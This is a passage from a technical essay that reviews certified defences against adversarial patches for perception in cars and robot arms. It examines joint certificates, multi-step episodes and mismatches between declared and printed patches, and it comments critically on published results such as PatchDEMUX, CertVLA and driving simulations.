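Premise 3 requires a joint certificate, which is a proof that several outputs computed from the same image all hold under the same attack. Two weaker claims don't meet this requirement. The first is that one method can certify several tasks. Masking, for example, yields certificates for classification, object detection and segmentation, but that doesn't mean any particular car has a certificate for all three. The second is that a car has separate certificates, perhaps one for its detector and one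 for its segmentation network, computed on different images and against different attacks.

### When separate certificates combine

Let Q₁, …, Qₘ be the properties that a system needs from m outputs, such as "the sign's label is correct" and "a box overlaps the van". If each property holds for all x′ in A(x), then

Q₁(x′) and Q₂(x′) and … and Qₘ(x′) for all x′ in A(x).

This follows by logic alone, with no further computation, whether the outputs come from one network or several. But every certificate must refer to the same image x and the same attack set A(x).

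If the tasks are certified against different sets of attacks, the joint certificate covers only the attacks in every set. Suppose a classifier is certified against a patch covering 2% of the image, a detector against a 1% patch far from the object, and a segmentation network against a 0.5% patch. The joint certificate then covers a 0.5% patch far from the object. If the segmentation network is instead certified for an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.17, the joint certificate is nearly useless against patches.

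Patch sizes also need a common scale, because two certificates "against 2% patches" may cover stickers of very different sizes. In a frame of 1,000 × 600 pixels, a square patch covering 2% of the area is about 110 pixels wide. If a detector crops out a sign at 100 × 100 pixels, that patch can hide the whole crop, while a patch covering 2% of the crop is only about 14 pixels wide.

For smoothing certificates, the error probabilities add up, so three certificates with 0.1% each give a joint certificate with up to 0.3%.

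### Between 10% and 60% of frames

The logic is simple, but few frames may satisfy it. Suppose three tasks have certificates on 80%, 70% and 60% of the frames in a test set. The joint share can't exceed 60%, and it reaches that figure only if every frame certified for the third task is also certified for the other two. In the worst case, the failures fall on different frames. The tasks then lack certificates on 20%, 30% and 40% of the frames, which adds up to 90% and leaves 10% with all three. In general, for shares p₁, …, pₘ,

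max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ joint share ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ).

If the failures were statistically independent, the share of inputs certified on all three tasks would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%. With ten tasks at 90% each, independence would give about 35%, while the lower limit without that assumption would be 0.

The true joint share may be closer to the upper limit, because a frame full of small or half-hidden objects is probably difficult for every task. The published results can't be used to check this, because each task has its own benchmark. Researchers would have to certify all the tasks on the same frames.

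The same arithmetic applies within a single task, because certified recall is measured per object and a planner needs every relevant object in the frame. If a frame contains five pedestrians and each independently has an 80% chance of a certificate, all five have one only about 33% of the time.

A frame without a joint certificate may still have a useful guarantee. For example, if a patch can spoil one output only from the left side of the image and another only from the right, no single patch can spoil both. Two defences use this kind of constraint for the labels of a classifier.

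### One yes-or-no question per label

A multi-label classifier decides for each class whether an image contains it. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies such classifiers against patches. A classifier for the 80 classes of COCO has 2⁸⁰ possible outputs, but it can also be treated as 80 binary classifiers, one per class. PatchDEMUX applies an existing single-label defence to each of them. The paper uses PatchCleanser, which certifies a label if the prediction stays correct under every pair of masks.

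For each test image, the program then counts three things:

- TP, the classes that are present and have a certificate;
- FN, the classes that are present but have none, so an attacker might hide them;
- FP, the classes that are absent but have no certificate, so an attacker might invent them.

Certified recall is TP/(TP + FN), and certified precision is TP/(TP + FP). Suppose an image contains a car, a person and a dog, and the program certifies the car and the person as present. If it also certifies all but two of the absent classes as absent, certified recall is 2/3 and certified precision is 2/4.

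Unlike ObjectSeeker's guarantee, this one covers false reports of objects that aren't there. If "person" is certified absent, no allowed patch can make the classifier report a person. But the output doesn't include locations or counts, so a planner couldn't use it to steer. In a picture of three pedestrians, the label "person" is correct even if the classifier has recognised only one of them.

Small objects are again the main difficulty. If one of the masks completely covers the only dog in an image, the classifier has to infer the dog's presence from the surroundings.

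### One patch in one place

Checking each label separately is too pessimistic when the attacker has only one patch. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an image with a dog, a bicycle and people, in which none of the three labels has a certificate. A patch in the bottom left corner might hide the dog and the bicycle, and a patch near the top might hide the people. Since the patch can't be in both places, the model will still detect at least one of the three.

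The program works this out from masked predictions it already has. For each uncertified label, it marks every mask that belongs to a pair with a wrong prediction. If a label has no mark at a given mask, it is safe from all patches that fit under that mask. The program counts the marks at each of the 36 masks. If k of the labels present lack certificates and the highest count is v, an attacker can hide at most v of them, so at least k − v survive.

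The result gives the number of labels guaranteed to survive, but not which ones. In the example, the label for people survives a patch in the corner, while the labels for the dog and the bicycle survive a patch near the top. At least one of the three labels is therefore guaranteed to survive, but a car that mainly needs to know about people has no guarantee for that label.

The table shows results for a vision transformer and a patch covering 2% of the image. Jacob and colleagues compute AP only over recall levels of 25% and above, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for object detectors.

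| Dataset | Clean AP, undefended | Clean AP, defended | Certified AP, each label separately | Certified AP, one patch location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 91.1% | 85.3% | 41.8% | 44.9% |
| VOC | 96.1% | 92.6% | 54.9% | 56.0% |

On COCO, using the patch's location adds about three points to certified AP. The gain is larger in the middle of the recall range, with certified precision rising from 51.0% to 56.0% at a certified recall of 50%. At a certified recall of 75%, certified precision is only 26.4%, so an operator who needs to find three quarters of the classes under any attack must accept that up to 74% of the reported classes could be false.

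Even these figures are slightly pessimistic, because the program computes the worst patch location separately for hidden labels and for invented labels. For an attacker who places the patch only to hide labels, certified AP on COCO is 46.0%, so combining two different locations seems to lower it by about one point.

Patch size matters much more. Without extra training on masked images, certified AP on COCO falls from 51.2% for a 0.5% patch to 38.0% for a 2% patch and 19.7% for an 8% patch. The extra training raises the result for a 2% patch to the 44.9% in the table. The argument from location no longer applies in this form when there are several patches, but certifying each label separately still works if the underlying defence can handle them.

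### Counting the attacker's votes once

CostCert, the method in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, uses a limit on the attacker's votes to guarantee that the true label stays in a classifier's ranked list of k labels.

CostCert is a voting defence in which each strip of the image casts one vote and a patch can change at most Δ votes. Earlier methods compare the true label with each rival label separately, and each time assume that the attacker can give that rival all Δ votes. With 1,000 classes and Δ = 50, this in effect allows the attacker 49,950 votes instead of 50.

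For example, suppose a patch can change five votes, and the strips it doesn't touch give nine votes to "stop", six to "yield" and five to "speed limit". With five extra votes, "yield" could reach 11 and "speed limit" 10, so checking each label separately would suggest that both could overtake "stop" and push it out of the top two. But drawing level with "stop" takes three extra votes for "yield" and four for "speed limit", seven in total. The attacker has only five, so "stop" stays in the top two.

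To apply this in general, the program counts only the votes that the patch can't touch. Let a₀ be this count for the true label and a_y the count for a rival y. If n labels, including the true one, already have at least a₀ such votes, the attacker has to lift k − n + 1 more labels to push the true label out of the top k. The cheapest way to do so costs

C = the sum of (a₀ − a_y) over the k − n + 1 strongest remaining rivals.

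If C is greater than Δ for every patch position, the true label has a top-k certificate. The program only has to sort the labels by their votes, so it doesn't list the possible ways of distributing the votes.

On ImageNet with a patch covering 2% of the image, comparing rival labels one at a time certified 52.1% of the images for the top five labels. CostCert certified 66.4% with the same classifier, so the gain comes entirely from better counting. For a single label, both methods certified 41.0%. PatchGuard's extra masking step raises the single-label figure to 43.5%, but PatchGuard certifies only 62.2% for the top five.

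On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes, CostCert certified that the true label would remain the top prediction for 30.1% of images and among the top five for 66.8%, against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. A planner could obey the most cautious of the five signs, but it would then often slow down for signs that aren't there.

PatchCleanser can't certify several true labels jointly, because its proof relies on all the relevant masked predictions agreeing on one label. CostCert could do so by applying its test to each true label. If all pass, they all stay in the list of predicted labels under the same attack. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification* leaves the formal proof and experiments for this extension to future work.

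### One set of masks for several heads

Many perception systems use one large network, the backbone, to compute features that several smaller networks, the heads, turn into labels, boxes and maps. A masking defence could run the backbone once per masked image and pass the features to every head.

Suppose the backbone takes 27 milliseconds and each of three heads takes 3. With 36 masks, three separate networks take 36 × 3 × 30 milliseconds, or about 3.2 seconds. Sharing the backbone cuts this by 60%, to 36 × (27 + 9) milliseconds, or about 1.3 seconds. But sharing also saves 60% without the defense, so the defended system still takes 36 times as long as the undefended one.

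The heads would also have to work with the same masks. ObjectSeeker normally hides everything on one side of a line, but its proof requires only that some mask hides the whole patch. PatchCleanser's square masks meet this condition for the declared patch size. They would also work for certified attack detection in segmentation if an inpainting model fills in the hidden pixels. Certified recovery in segmentation, however, uses images in which only about a fifth of the columns are visible, and an object detector would probably find little in them. A shared set of 36 masks could therefore support certified recovery for the boxes but only attack detection for the segmentation map.

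PatchDEMUX reads all 80 labels from the same masked images. Using 36 masks, Jacob and colleagues measured a median time of 1.45 seconds per image for one label. Eighty separate runs would take 116 seconds, but the shared procedure took 5.7 seconds. The time rises with the number of labels because PatchCleanser needs a second round of masks whenever predictions disagree, and a disagreement on at least one label is more likely when there are 80. This increase is limited because there are only 666 masked versions of the image, however many labels there are.

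Even so, 5.7 seconds is about 180 times as long as the undefended classifier takes. The 80 labels are also an easier case than heads for different tasks, because they need the same features and tolerate the same blank areas. The measurement doesn't show how much accuracy a detector and a segmentation head would lose if they shared one backbone on masked images.

### The pose of a camera

A vehicle also needs to know its own pose, which is its position (three coordinates) and orientation (three angles). *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) uses a single image of an object of known shape to compute a set of poses that provably contains the true one. The method works backwards from the camera's geometry instead of certifying a neural network. It uses reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every possible result of a calculation when its inputs vary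 within given ranges.

Before operation, the program divides the range of possible poses into boxes. For each box, it computes where each corner of the object could appear in the image and which pixels the object could occupy. When an image arrives, the program discards every box whose poses couldn't have produced it. In each remaining box, every corner must lie in a switched-on pixel within the region computed for that corner. A corner's position in the image depends almost linearly on the pose, so this condition rules out part of the box. The program adds a bound for the non-linear remainder so that it never rules out the true pose.

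Ladner and colleagues simulated an aircraft landing with runway markings in view. For the number "30" painted on the runway, they prepared 5,979 boxes in just under two hours. An average of 42 boxes remained after the first check, and the final set filled 0.16% of the original range of poses. They also took 138 real images of a warning sign for slow vehicles. After basic noise removal, the final set filled 1.2% of the range, and processing took about two seconds per image. The computed set contained the true pose in every test.

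The percentages refer to a six-dimensional volume, so they suggest more precision than there is. If the reduction were equal in every dimension, 0.16% of the volume would leave each coordinate and angle with about a third of its original range, and 1.2% would leave nearly half. The sets in the experiments don't shrink equally in every dimension, but a small volume alone doesn't show that a vehicle's distance from the runway is known accurately.

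The proof also holds only if the target consists of flat polygons of known shape, is clearly visible, and is the only such object in view. The method uses an event camera, whose pixels respond to changes in brightness, and reduces each image to pixels that are on or off. In the tests with real images, noise could flip up to 1% of the pixels (3,072) but couldn't switch off those along the target's edges.

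That budget would formally include a 55-pixel square beside the sign. But Ladner and colleagues chose it to match the highest noise level they observed, so in the noisiest images, noise alone can use up the whole budget. A sticker across the edge of the sign breaks the assumption of known geometry, and they list manipulation of the target as a limitation. The certificate therefore covers sensor noise under known geometry, but doesn't yet protect against someone altering the sign.

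### Tracking, depth, lanes and point clouds

There is much less evidence for several other tasks. The survey by Xiang and colleagues lists no patch defence for tracking, depth estimation, lane detection or point clouds, although it cites an attack that interferes with lane detection using a dirty-looking patch on the road.

The existing certificates don't transfer automatically, because each task requires certifying a different property. Depth estimation assigns a distance to each pixel, so a useful certificate would bound the error in metres. A lane detector returns curves, so its certificate should bound how far each curve can move sideways. A tracker has to maintain a pedestrian's identity across frames, so its certificate must cover a sequence of attacked images. Median smoothing can bound any fixed list of numbers, including distances, but only against input changes with a small ℓ2 norm.

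Ladner and colleagues report that existing verification of learned pose estimators, including those that first locate characteristic points on an object, covers only local robustness, meaning robustness to small changes around a given input. They also point to methods that compute certified poses from partial point clouds, but "certifiable" in that field often means that an algorithm can prove it has found the best solution to its fitting problem. If an attacker has moved the points, the best fit may still be the wrong pose.

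### Does a second sensor help?

A second sensor might make certification easier. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a system that uses depth information when certification fails for the camera image. Suppose a car stops if either its camera or its lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, reports an obstacle. An attacker then has to defeat both sensors to hide the obstacle. If detection is certified in 60% of frames for the camera and 50% for the lidar, at least one sensor's certificate holds in 60% to 100% of frames.

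The same rule makes false stops harder to rule out, because the car now stops if either sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there. A guarantee against false stops therefore needs certificates from both sensors. With the same shares of 60% and 50%, both certificates hold in only 10% to 50% of frames. Requiring both sensors to agree before the car stops would reverse the two results. Adding a second sensor therefore improves one guarantee and weakens the other, unless the system has another way to decide which sensor is right.

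An attacker may be able to fool both sensors with one physical object that has a printed surface to change the camera image and an unusual shape to change the laser measurements. The attack set then has to contain pairs (x′, z′) of a camera image and a lidar measurement that the same object can produce.

This objection doesn't apply if the camera's certificate covers everything the object can do to the camera image, because the car then finds the obstacle whatever happens to the lidar. It applies when a designer assumes that the second sensor is clean because the attack was aimed at the first. That assumption is reasonable for a flat sticker, which barely changes the shape of a surface, but not for an object that the attacker has shaped. It is also wrong if the depth information comes from the same camera image, because both inputs then contain the patch.

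The argument works when a simple rule combines two separate detectors. But if a single network mixes camera and lidar features early, a patch in the camera image can influence the entire output, so the combined network needs a new proof.

PatchDEMUX shows that the first half of premise 3 can hold on some images for a system that relies only on image-level labels. It fails at present for a car that needs boxes, a map of the people in view and distances from the same frame, because a joint certificate needs a guarantee for each of these outputs, and the guarantees for people and distances are too weak or missing. A second sensor could make some of these guarantees unnecessary, but the designer would have to prove this for the pairs of measurements that one object can produce.

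## Certifying actions over time

A car that brakes for a stop sign processes dozens of frames before it stops, and each of its actions changes what the camera sees next. The second half of premise 3 requires a guarantee for this whole sequence. Certificates computed on a recorded drive don't automatically provide one, because they cover only altered versions of the recorded frames. An attacked car may brake slightly later and then see frames that aren't in the recording.

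The one simple exception is a car that acts only on its own speed and on labels that provably stay the same under attack. It takes the same first action as an unattacked car, so it reaches the same place and sees the same scene apart from the patch, and this repeats until the end of the drive. The argument fails if a certificate allows some tolerance. A box with a guaranteed IoU of 0.5 can move enough to change how the car brakes, and the certificates for the recorded frames then no longer apply.

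### Every query must pass

The system queries its network for each action, and an episode is certified only if every query passes. If each query passes independently with probability 0.98, an episode of 50 queries passes with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. For 90% of such episodes to pass, each query would need to pass with probability of about 0.998. Ten seconds of driving at 20 frames per second takes 200 queries, and fewer than 2% of such drives would pass if each query passed with probability 0.98.

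These figures are probably too pessimistic, because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to fail together. Researchers have to measure the true share on whole episodes, just as they have to measure it for several tasks in one frame.

### Agreement between continuous actions

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms. It defends vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movement commands. At each query the model returns a short series of commands, and the robot executes the first few before the next query. The attacker may set the pixels in one region of the image to any values and move that region between queries, as long as it always fits in a square of the declared size.

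CertVLA takes its covering masks from PatchCleanser, which looks for identical labels under pairs of masks. Two continuous commands are rarely identical, even if both would pick up the same cup, so CertVLA measures how far apart they are. It divides the difference in each coordinate by the largest possible difference from the first prediction, then averages over all coordinates and executed commands. For example, if a coordinate ranges from −1 to 1 and the first prediction is 0.2, the largest possible difference is 1.2. A second prediction of 0.5 then has a distance of 0.3/1.2 = 0.25.

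Some pairs of masks hide the cup itself and change the action even without an attack. Lu and colleagues therefore measure the usual distance Qᵢⱼ for each pair on clean episodes (the 95th percentile) and divide by it:

zᵢⱼ = d(Aᵢⱼ, Aᵢ) / Qᵢⱼ.

Aᵢ is the action predicted under mask i alone, Aᵢⱼ is the action predicted under masks i and j together, and d is the distance between them. A tiny constant added to Qᵢⱼ prevents division by zero. An episode passes if

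for every query there is some first mask i such that zᵢⱼ ≤ τ for all second masks j.

Suppose there are three masks and the threshold τ is 1.2. With mask 1 in place, adding each of the others gives scores of 0.9 and 1.5, so the program rejects mask 1. With mask 2 in place, the scores are 0.7 and 1.1, so mask 2 passes and the robot executes A₂. If no first mask passes, the robot still executes one of the candidate actions, but the episode is no longer certified.

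Conformal calibration sets τ. For each clean episode, the program computes the smallest threshold at which that episode would pass:

S = max over queries, min over first masks, max over second masks, of zᵢⱼ.

It then chooses τ so that at least a share 1 − α of future clean episodes of the same kind will pass.

### What the certificate guarantees

The program accepts a first mask only after trying it with every second mask. One of those second masks hides the patch, so the attack can't affect the resulting prediction. The executed action is within τ·Qᵢⱼ of that prediction (plus the tiny constant), so each certified action is close to one the model would have predicted from the same position without the attack, whatever the patch looks like.

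The robot runs this test on the images it receives, so an attacker can try to make the test fail. For a single query, the guarantee resembles certified attack detection, in that the action either is close to an attack-free prediction or is not certified.

The comparison starts from the position the robot has reached, which may differ from where it would have been without an attack. The theorem doesn't limit the total drift, so if the tolerance allows a shift of 1 millimetre per query, the shifts could add up to 5 centimetres over 50 queries unless the model corrects them.

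### From certified actions to a finished task

Lu and colleagues therefore add a condition, which they call dual-mask rollout correctness. It requires the task to succeed in every episode whose executed actions all lie close enough to some clean two-mask prediction. If this condition holds, every certified episode succeeds.

This condition covers every permitted sequence of actions and every position those sequences lead to, so it can't be checked on a short list of masked images, as PatchCleanser's two-mask condition can. Lu and colleagues assume the condition holds without checking it, although they report that the models keep behaving usefully under randomly chosen masks. Most of the guarantee comes from this assumption, because it already includes the claim that episodes of this kind succeed.

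A single certified episode that failed would disprove the condition for that task. The main results can't show such an episode because they count an episode as certified only if it also succeeded.

Lu and colleagues separate the two claims to avoid confusing observed success with a proof. The robot can observe whether its actions pass the test, but success also depends on the environment. This is a good reason, and the separation makes the unproven step easy to find. The separation is less clear in their headline figure, certified success, which is the share of episodes that passed every query and succeeded under the attacks they tried. Another attack might make more queries fail, so certified success isn't a lower bound for all attacks in the way that certified accuracy is for a test set.

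### Four models and one robot

The table shows average results on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks. The attacks used either a patch in the scene or a printed texture on an object.

| Model | Patch: success | Patch: certified success | Texture: success | Texture: certified success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
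| π₀ | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π₀.₅ | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The averages hide large differences between types of task. On tasks about spatial relations, π₀ succeeded in 82% of the episodes with a patch, but only 36% were also certified. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 40% of long tasks with an attacked texture. The results also lack success rates for undefended models under the same attacks, so they don't show how much the defence contributed.

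Lu and colleagues ran a pick-and-place task with π₀.₅ on a real robot arm, ten times in each setting. The robot succeeded in 90% of the trials without a patch, 40% with one, and 60% with both the patch and the defence. Only 30% were certified successes. The improvement from 40% to 60% is a difference of two trials, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about two times in three if the defence had no effect.

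The main results use α = 0.5, so the calibration guarantees only that at least half of clean episodes pass. Lowering α would raise the guaranteed share, but it would also raise τ and let certified actions deviate further from the attack-free prediction. When few scores are tied, conformal calibration should also keep the average pass rate close to 50%. Yet the certified success rates in simulation range from 56% to 94%, even though the attacks should, if anything, lower them. Either the calibration sets happened to give lenient thresholds, or the calibration and test episodes differed in some other way. Lu and colleagues don't address this discrepancy in their discussion of the results.

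The certificate also requires the corrupted area to fit inside the declared square in each camera view. A sticker near the target grows in the wrist camera's image as the arm approaches, and a texture covering a large object may never fit. Both success rates fell when Lu and colleagues declared a larger patch. Two cameras usually see the same patch in different places, so the masks must hide it in both images at once. The covering set is defined for only one region, and covering every combination of positions could square the number of masks required.

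Computation is another obstacle. One experiment uses an 8 × 8 grid of masks, which gives 2,080 different masked versions of each input. A query takes about 65 forward passes if the first mask meets the test, and each pass runs OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters.

### One budget for the whole episode

An episode can be certified even if some queries fail. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) certifies an episode's total reward, such as the score in a game of Pong. The agent adds Gaussian noise to each observation, and the certificate guarantees that the total reward stays above a threshold even if some actions change. The guarantee also holds against an attacker who watches the agent and adapts.

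*Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the attack set limits the total change across all frames. A patch makes a large change in every frame, so it quickly exceeds this limit. But the idea of certifying reward suits driving, because a car can misread a few frames and still stop in time.

### Missed frames that do no harm

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether a car would still stop if its detector often missed the stop sign. They printed stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them on a real road from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often several detectors missed the sign at each distance. They then made a driving simulator drop detections at the same rates. The most effective attack hid the sign from its detector 71% of the time, but the simulated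 car did not cross the stop line in any run at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

The car could stop because it had a tracker, which keeps a record of each object between frames. In Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the tracker drops an object only after six missed frames in a row. If an attack hides the sign in 60% of frames independently, the chance that six given frames are all misses is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If it hides the sign in 98% of frames, the chance is about 89%. The attacker's per-frame success rates multiply, just as the defender's per-query success rates do over a 50-query episode.

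The attack also has to make the detector miss the sign before the car reaches its braking point. At 30 miles per hour, the braking distance is about 15 metres. One attack succeeded 53% of the time overall, but the detector still found the sign in 90% of the frames taken from 15 to 20 metres away.

Wang and colleagues then optimised the patterns for this critical stretch, and violations rose from 0% to about 70% on average. For one detector at 35 miles per hour, the attack's overall success rate rose only from 41% to 62%, but violations rose from 0% to 100%. A modest change in the detector's average performance can therefore determine whether the car stops.

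The reassuring result for the original attacks also does not hold in every setting. With gentler braking and Apollo's tracker settings, one of them caused violations in 20% of the runs. A printed T-shirt designed to hide pedestrians led to collisions in 47% of the runs even before Wang and colleagues improved it. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that attacked stop signs delayed automatic braking in another simulator, so the car drove past the sign. The simulation by Wang and colleagues also dropped detections independently of one another, but real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, so a tracker is more likely to lose the sign.

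A certificate could use the tracker's memory. Once Apollo has registered the sign, the tracker would keep it even if the detector lacked a certificate for up to five frames in a row. None of the certified detectors described earlier has a proof that uses this memory, and Wang and colleagues left testing those detectors in a complete driving system to future work.

A slow defence would lose much of this benefit. At 35 miles per hour, a car that first sees the sign at 45 metres and needs 20 metres to brake has 1.6 seconds to react. A defence running at two frames per second processes three frames in that time, but Apollo's tracker needs four detections in a row to register an object. *AdROD* (2026) describes a related problem for an uncertified defence. One version of that defence confirms an attack only after the tracked sign has been missing for several frames, and at high speed this delay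 uses up braking distance. At 35 miles per hour and 20 frames per second, a car travels nearly 8 metres in ten frames.

### Errors that persist

A tracker can bridge a short gap but can't correct an error that lasts for seconds. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors in OpenPilot, an open-source program that can steer and brake more than 300 models of car. The researchers changed the network's outputs directly, by amounts taken from earlier patch attacks. Some changes shifted the reported distance to the car ahead by 10 to 38 metres, and others altered the predicted curvature of the path by 3%.

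All the simulations with an attack ended in an accident when no safety function or driver intervened. Without an attack, 12 of 120 did, including ten in which the car ahead braked suddenly. Automatic emergency braking prevented every accident caused by a false distance when it had its own sensor, but only 19% of them when it relied on the attacked data.

Steering errors were harder to handle. Independent emergency braking prevented 41% of the accidents they caused. Adding command limits and a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds raised this to 53%. A driver who reacts within one second prevented 78% without any automatic help. When both errors occurred together, a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds prevented 69% of accidents alone. Adding emergency braking and command limits reduced this to 52%, mainly because the automatic brake overrode the driver.

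Chen and colleagues' simulations suggest that a redundant sensor could make it easier to certify that a car avoids hitting the one ahead, if that sensor is independent of the first. They also show that adding a safety function can make the outcome worse. There is even less evidence on systems that map images directly to steering, and *AD²* (2026) describes research on their robustness in closed-loop driving as very limited.

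### Proving that a car stops

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) proves a property of a car's motion. In the benchmark, one network estimates the distance to a stationary obstacle from a 32 × 32 pixel image, and a second network chooses how hard to brake. The car must stop before the obstacle within 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds.

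*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) points out that safety is hard to define in terms of pixels. Akinwande and colleagues define it by distance and speed instead, and replace the camera with a surrogate network that generates the images the car might see in each state. Their program starts with a small range of distances and speeds. It bounds all the images the surrogate can generate for that range, then all the braking commands those images can cause, then all the states the car can reach next. It repeats this for every step. Because the bounds widen with each step, the program also works backwards from a collision to find every state that could lead to it.

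The researchers divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. For greyscale images, the program proved that the car stops in time from every state in 6,536 cells, and found at least one crash in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a data-centre graphics card. The best earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. For colour images, the program had verified 4,677 cells after 550 hours and left 1,825 undecided, most of which it hadn't analysed yet.

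Most of the crashes probably have little to do with vision. Full braking in this benchmark slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so stopping from speed v takes at least v²/15.86 metres. That is more than the available distance in about 32% of the grid's area, where the car can't stop in time whatever the camera shows.

The guarantee holds for the surrogate, but no proof extends it to a real camera. The complete greyscale result uses an older surrogate, which according to Akinwande and colleagues reproduces the scene's average brightness but loses its structure. Their own surrogate is more faithful, but they trained and tested it only on simulated images.

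The proof also doesn't cover patches, because the surrogates reproduce only ordinary variation between images, such as changes in lighting. A patch could in principle be included in the calculation, as in bound propagation for classifiers, but this would widen the bounds considerably at every step. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) found that even without an attacker, a wide range of starting states produces such varied images that the bounds on the car's actions become loose. None of these methods shows that a car will stop safely with a patch in view, so the second half of premise 3 remains unproven for driving.

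## The assumed patch and the patch a camera sees

Premise 4 requires real attacks to lie inside the declared attack set. This premise should be easiest to satisfy when the attack is a patch, for example when someone prints a pattern, sticks it on a sign and changes nothing else. Even then, the printed patch can differ from the declared one in five ways.

| Parameter | Usual declaration | Printed sticker seen from a moving car |
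|---|---|---|
| Number | One | As many as the attacker puts up |
| Shape | Upright square | Any outline, at any angle |
| Size | A fixed share of the image, often 1% or 2% | Grows as the car approaches |
| Position | Anywhere, with a new choice for each image | Stays on one object |
| Content | Any pixel values, with a new choice for each image | One print, within the limits of ink, light and camera |

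The first three differences can put a sticker outside the attack set, where the certificate doesn't apply. The last two give the attacker in the proof more freedom than a real attacker has, so some images may lack a certificate even though no real sticker could cause an error on them.

### A 30-centimetre sticker

A flat object W metres wide that faces the camera at a distance of Z metres spans f·W/Z pixels, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For example, if f is 1,000 and the frame measures 1,280 × 720 pixels, a square sticker 30 centimetres wide spans 30 pixels at 10 metres and 120 pixels at 2.5 metres. A square patch covering 2% of the frame is 136 pixels wide, so the sticker exceeds that size only when it is closer than about 2.2 metres. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour covers that distance in 0.14 seconds. For a 1% patch, the usual choice for detectors, the corresponding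 distance is about 3.1 metres.

Larger prints exceed the assumed patch size from farther away. A poster covering a whole 75-centimetre sign fills more than 2% of the frame once the camera is within 5.5 metres. A poster two metres wide on the back of a lorry does so at nearly 15 metres, and in slow traffic a car may follow the lorry more closely than that for minutes.

A sign classifier receives a crop around the sign instead of the whole frame. If the crop fits the 75-centimetre sign exactly, the 30-centimetre sticker fills (30/75)² = 16% of it at every distance, because the sign and the sticker scale together in the image. The same sticker in the same frame can therefore be inside a 2% set for the detector but outside one for the classifier. To stay within 2% of this crop, a square sticker could be at most 10.6 centimetres wide. If the crop includes 15 centimetres of background on each side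 of the sign, the 30-centimetre sticker still fills 8% of it.

At 15 metres the sticker fills only 0.04% of the frame, but it lies on the sign the detector has to find. ObjectSeeker hides everything on one side of a line, so if the sticker is in the middle of the sign, any mask that hides it leaves at most 30% of the sign visible, regardless of distance.

### Declaring a larger patch

The defender can assume a larger patch, since a certificate for one square covers every smaller patch that fits inside it, but this lowers certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues measured the drop for PatchCleanser on ImageNet, using 36 masks throughout. Certified accuracy was 62.1% for the standard patch of 32 × 32 pixels, 46.1% for 64 × 64, and 20.5% for 112 × 112, which is a quarter of the image. Clean accuracy was still above 80% at the largest size.

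When the image is cropped tightly to the sign and enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels, the 30-centimetre sticker is about 90 pixels wide. On ImageNet, certified accuracy for a patch of that size would be between 20.5% and 46.1%. A traffic-sign classifier has far fewer classes, so its certified accuracy could be quite different.

Underestimating the patch size is worse than overestimating it, because masks built for too small a patch leave part of the real one visible and the proof fails. A defender who doesn't know the size of the attacker's patch still has to assume a maximum. ObjectSeeker's masks don't depend on the patch size, but its certificates do. Xiang and colleagues point out that nobody can certify robustness against an attacker with unknown and unlimited capabilities.

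*Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) proposes estimating the patch size and passing the estimate to an existing certified defence. The certificate then depends on the estimate, so the estimate would need its own proof. If an attacker can design a patch that looks smaller than it is, the defence's masks no longer cover it.

### Tape, circles and tilted squares

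A certificate covers a sticker of any shape that fits within the declared region, so a certificate for a square patch also covers a round sticker that fits inside the square. But a square sticker turned by 45 degrees needs an upright square with twice its area, and a strip of tape may not fit even if its area is smaller than the region's. For example, a 3 × 150 pixel strip has less than half the area of a 32 × 32 pixel square but is almost five times as long.

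Xiang and colleagues extended PatchCleanser to every rectangle that covers at most 1% of the image, or 501 pixels. There are thousands of these, but they all fit inside at least one of six:

5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5 pixels.

A rectangle 8 pixels high, for instance, can be at most 62 pixels wide, so it fits inside the second of the six shapes. The defence uses masks for all six. On 500 ImageNet images, it certified 49.8% against any such rectangle, compared with 68.2% against a 1% square alone.

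ObjectSeeker's half-image masks are less sensitive to patch shape. With the same masks, Xiang and colleagues certified between 16.8% and 21.3% of the objects in VOC against a 1% patch over the object, for aspect ratios from 16:1 to 1:16. Each figure assumes a single known ratio. If the attacker can choose among these ratios, certified recall can't exceed the lowest figure, 16.8%.

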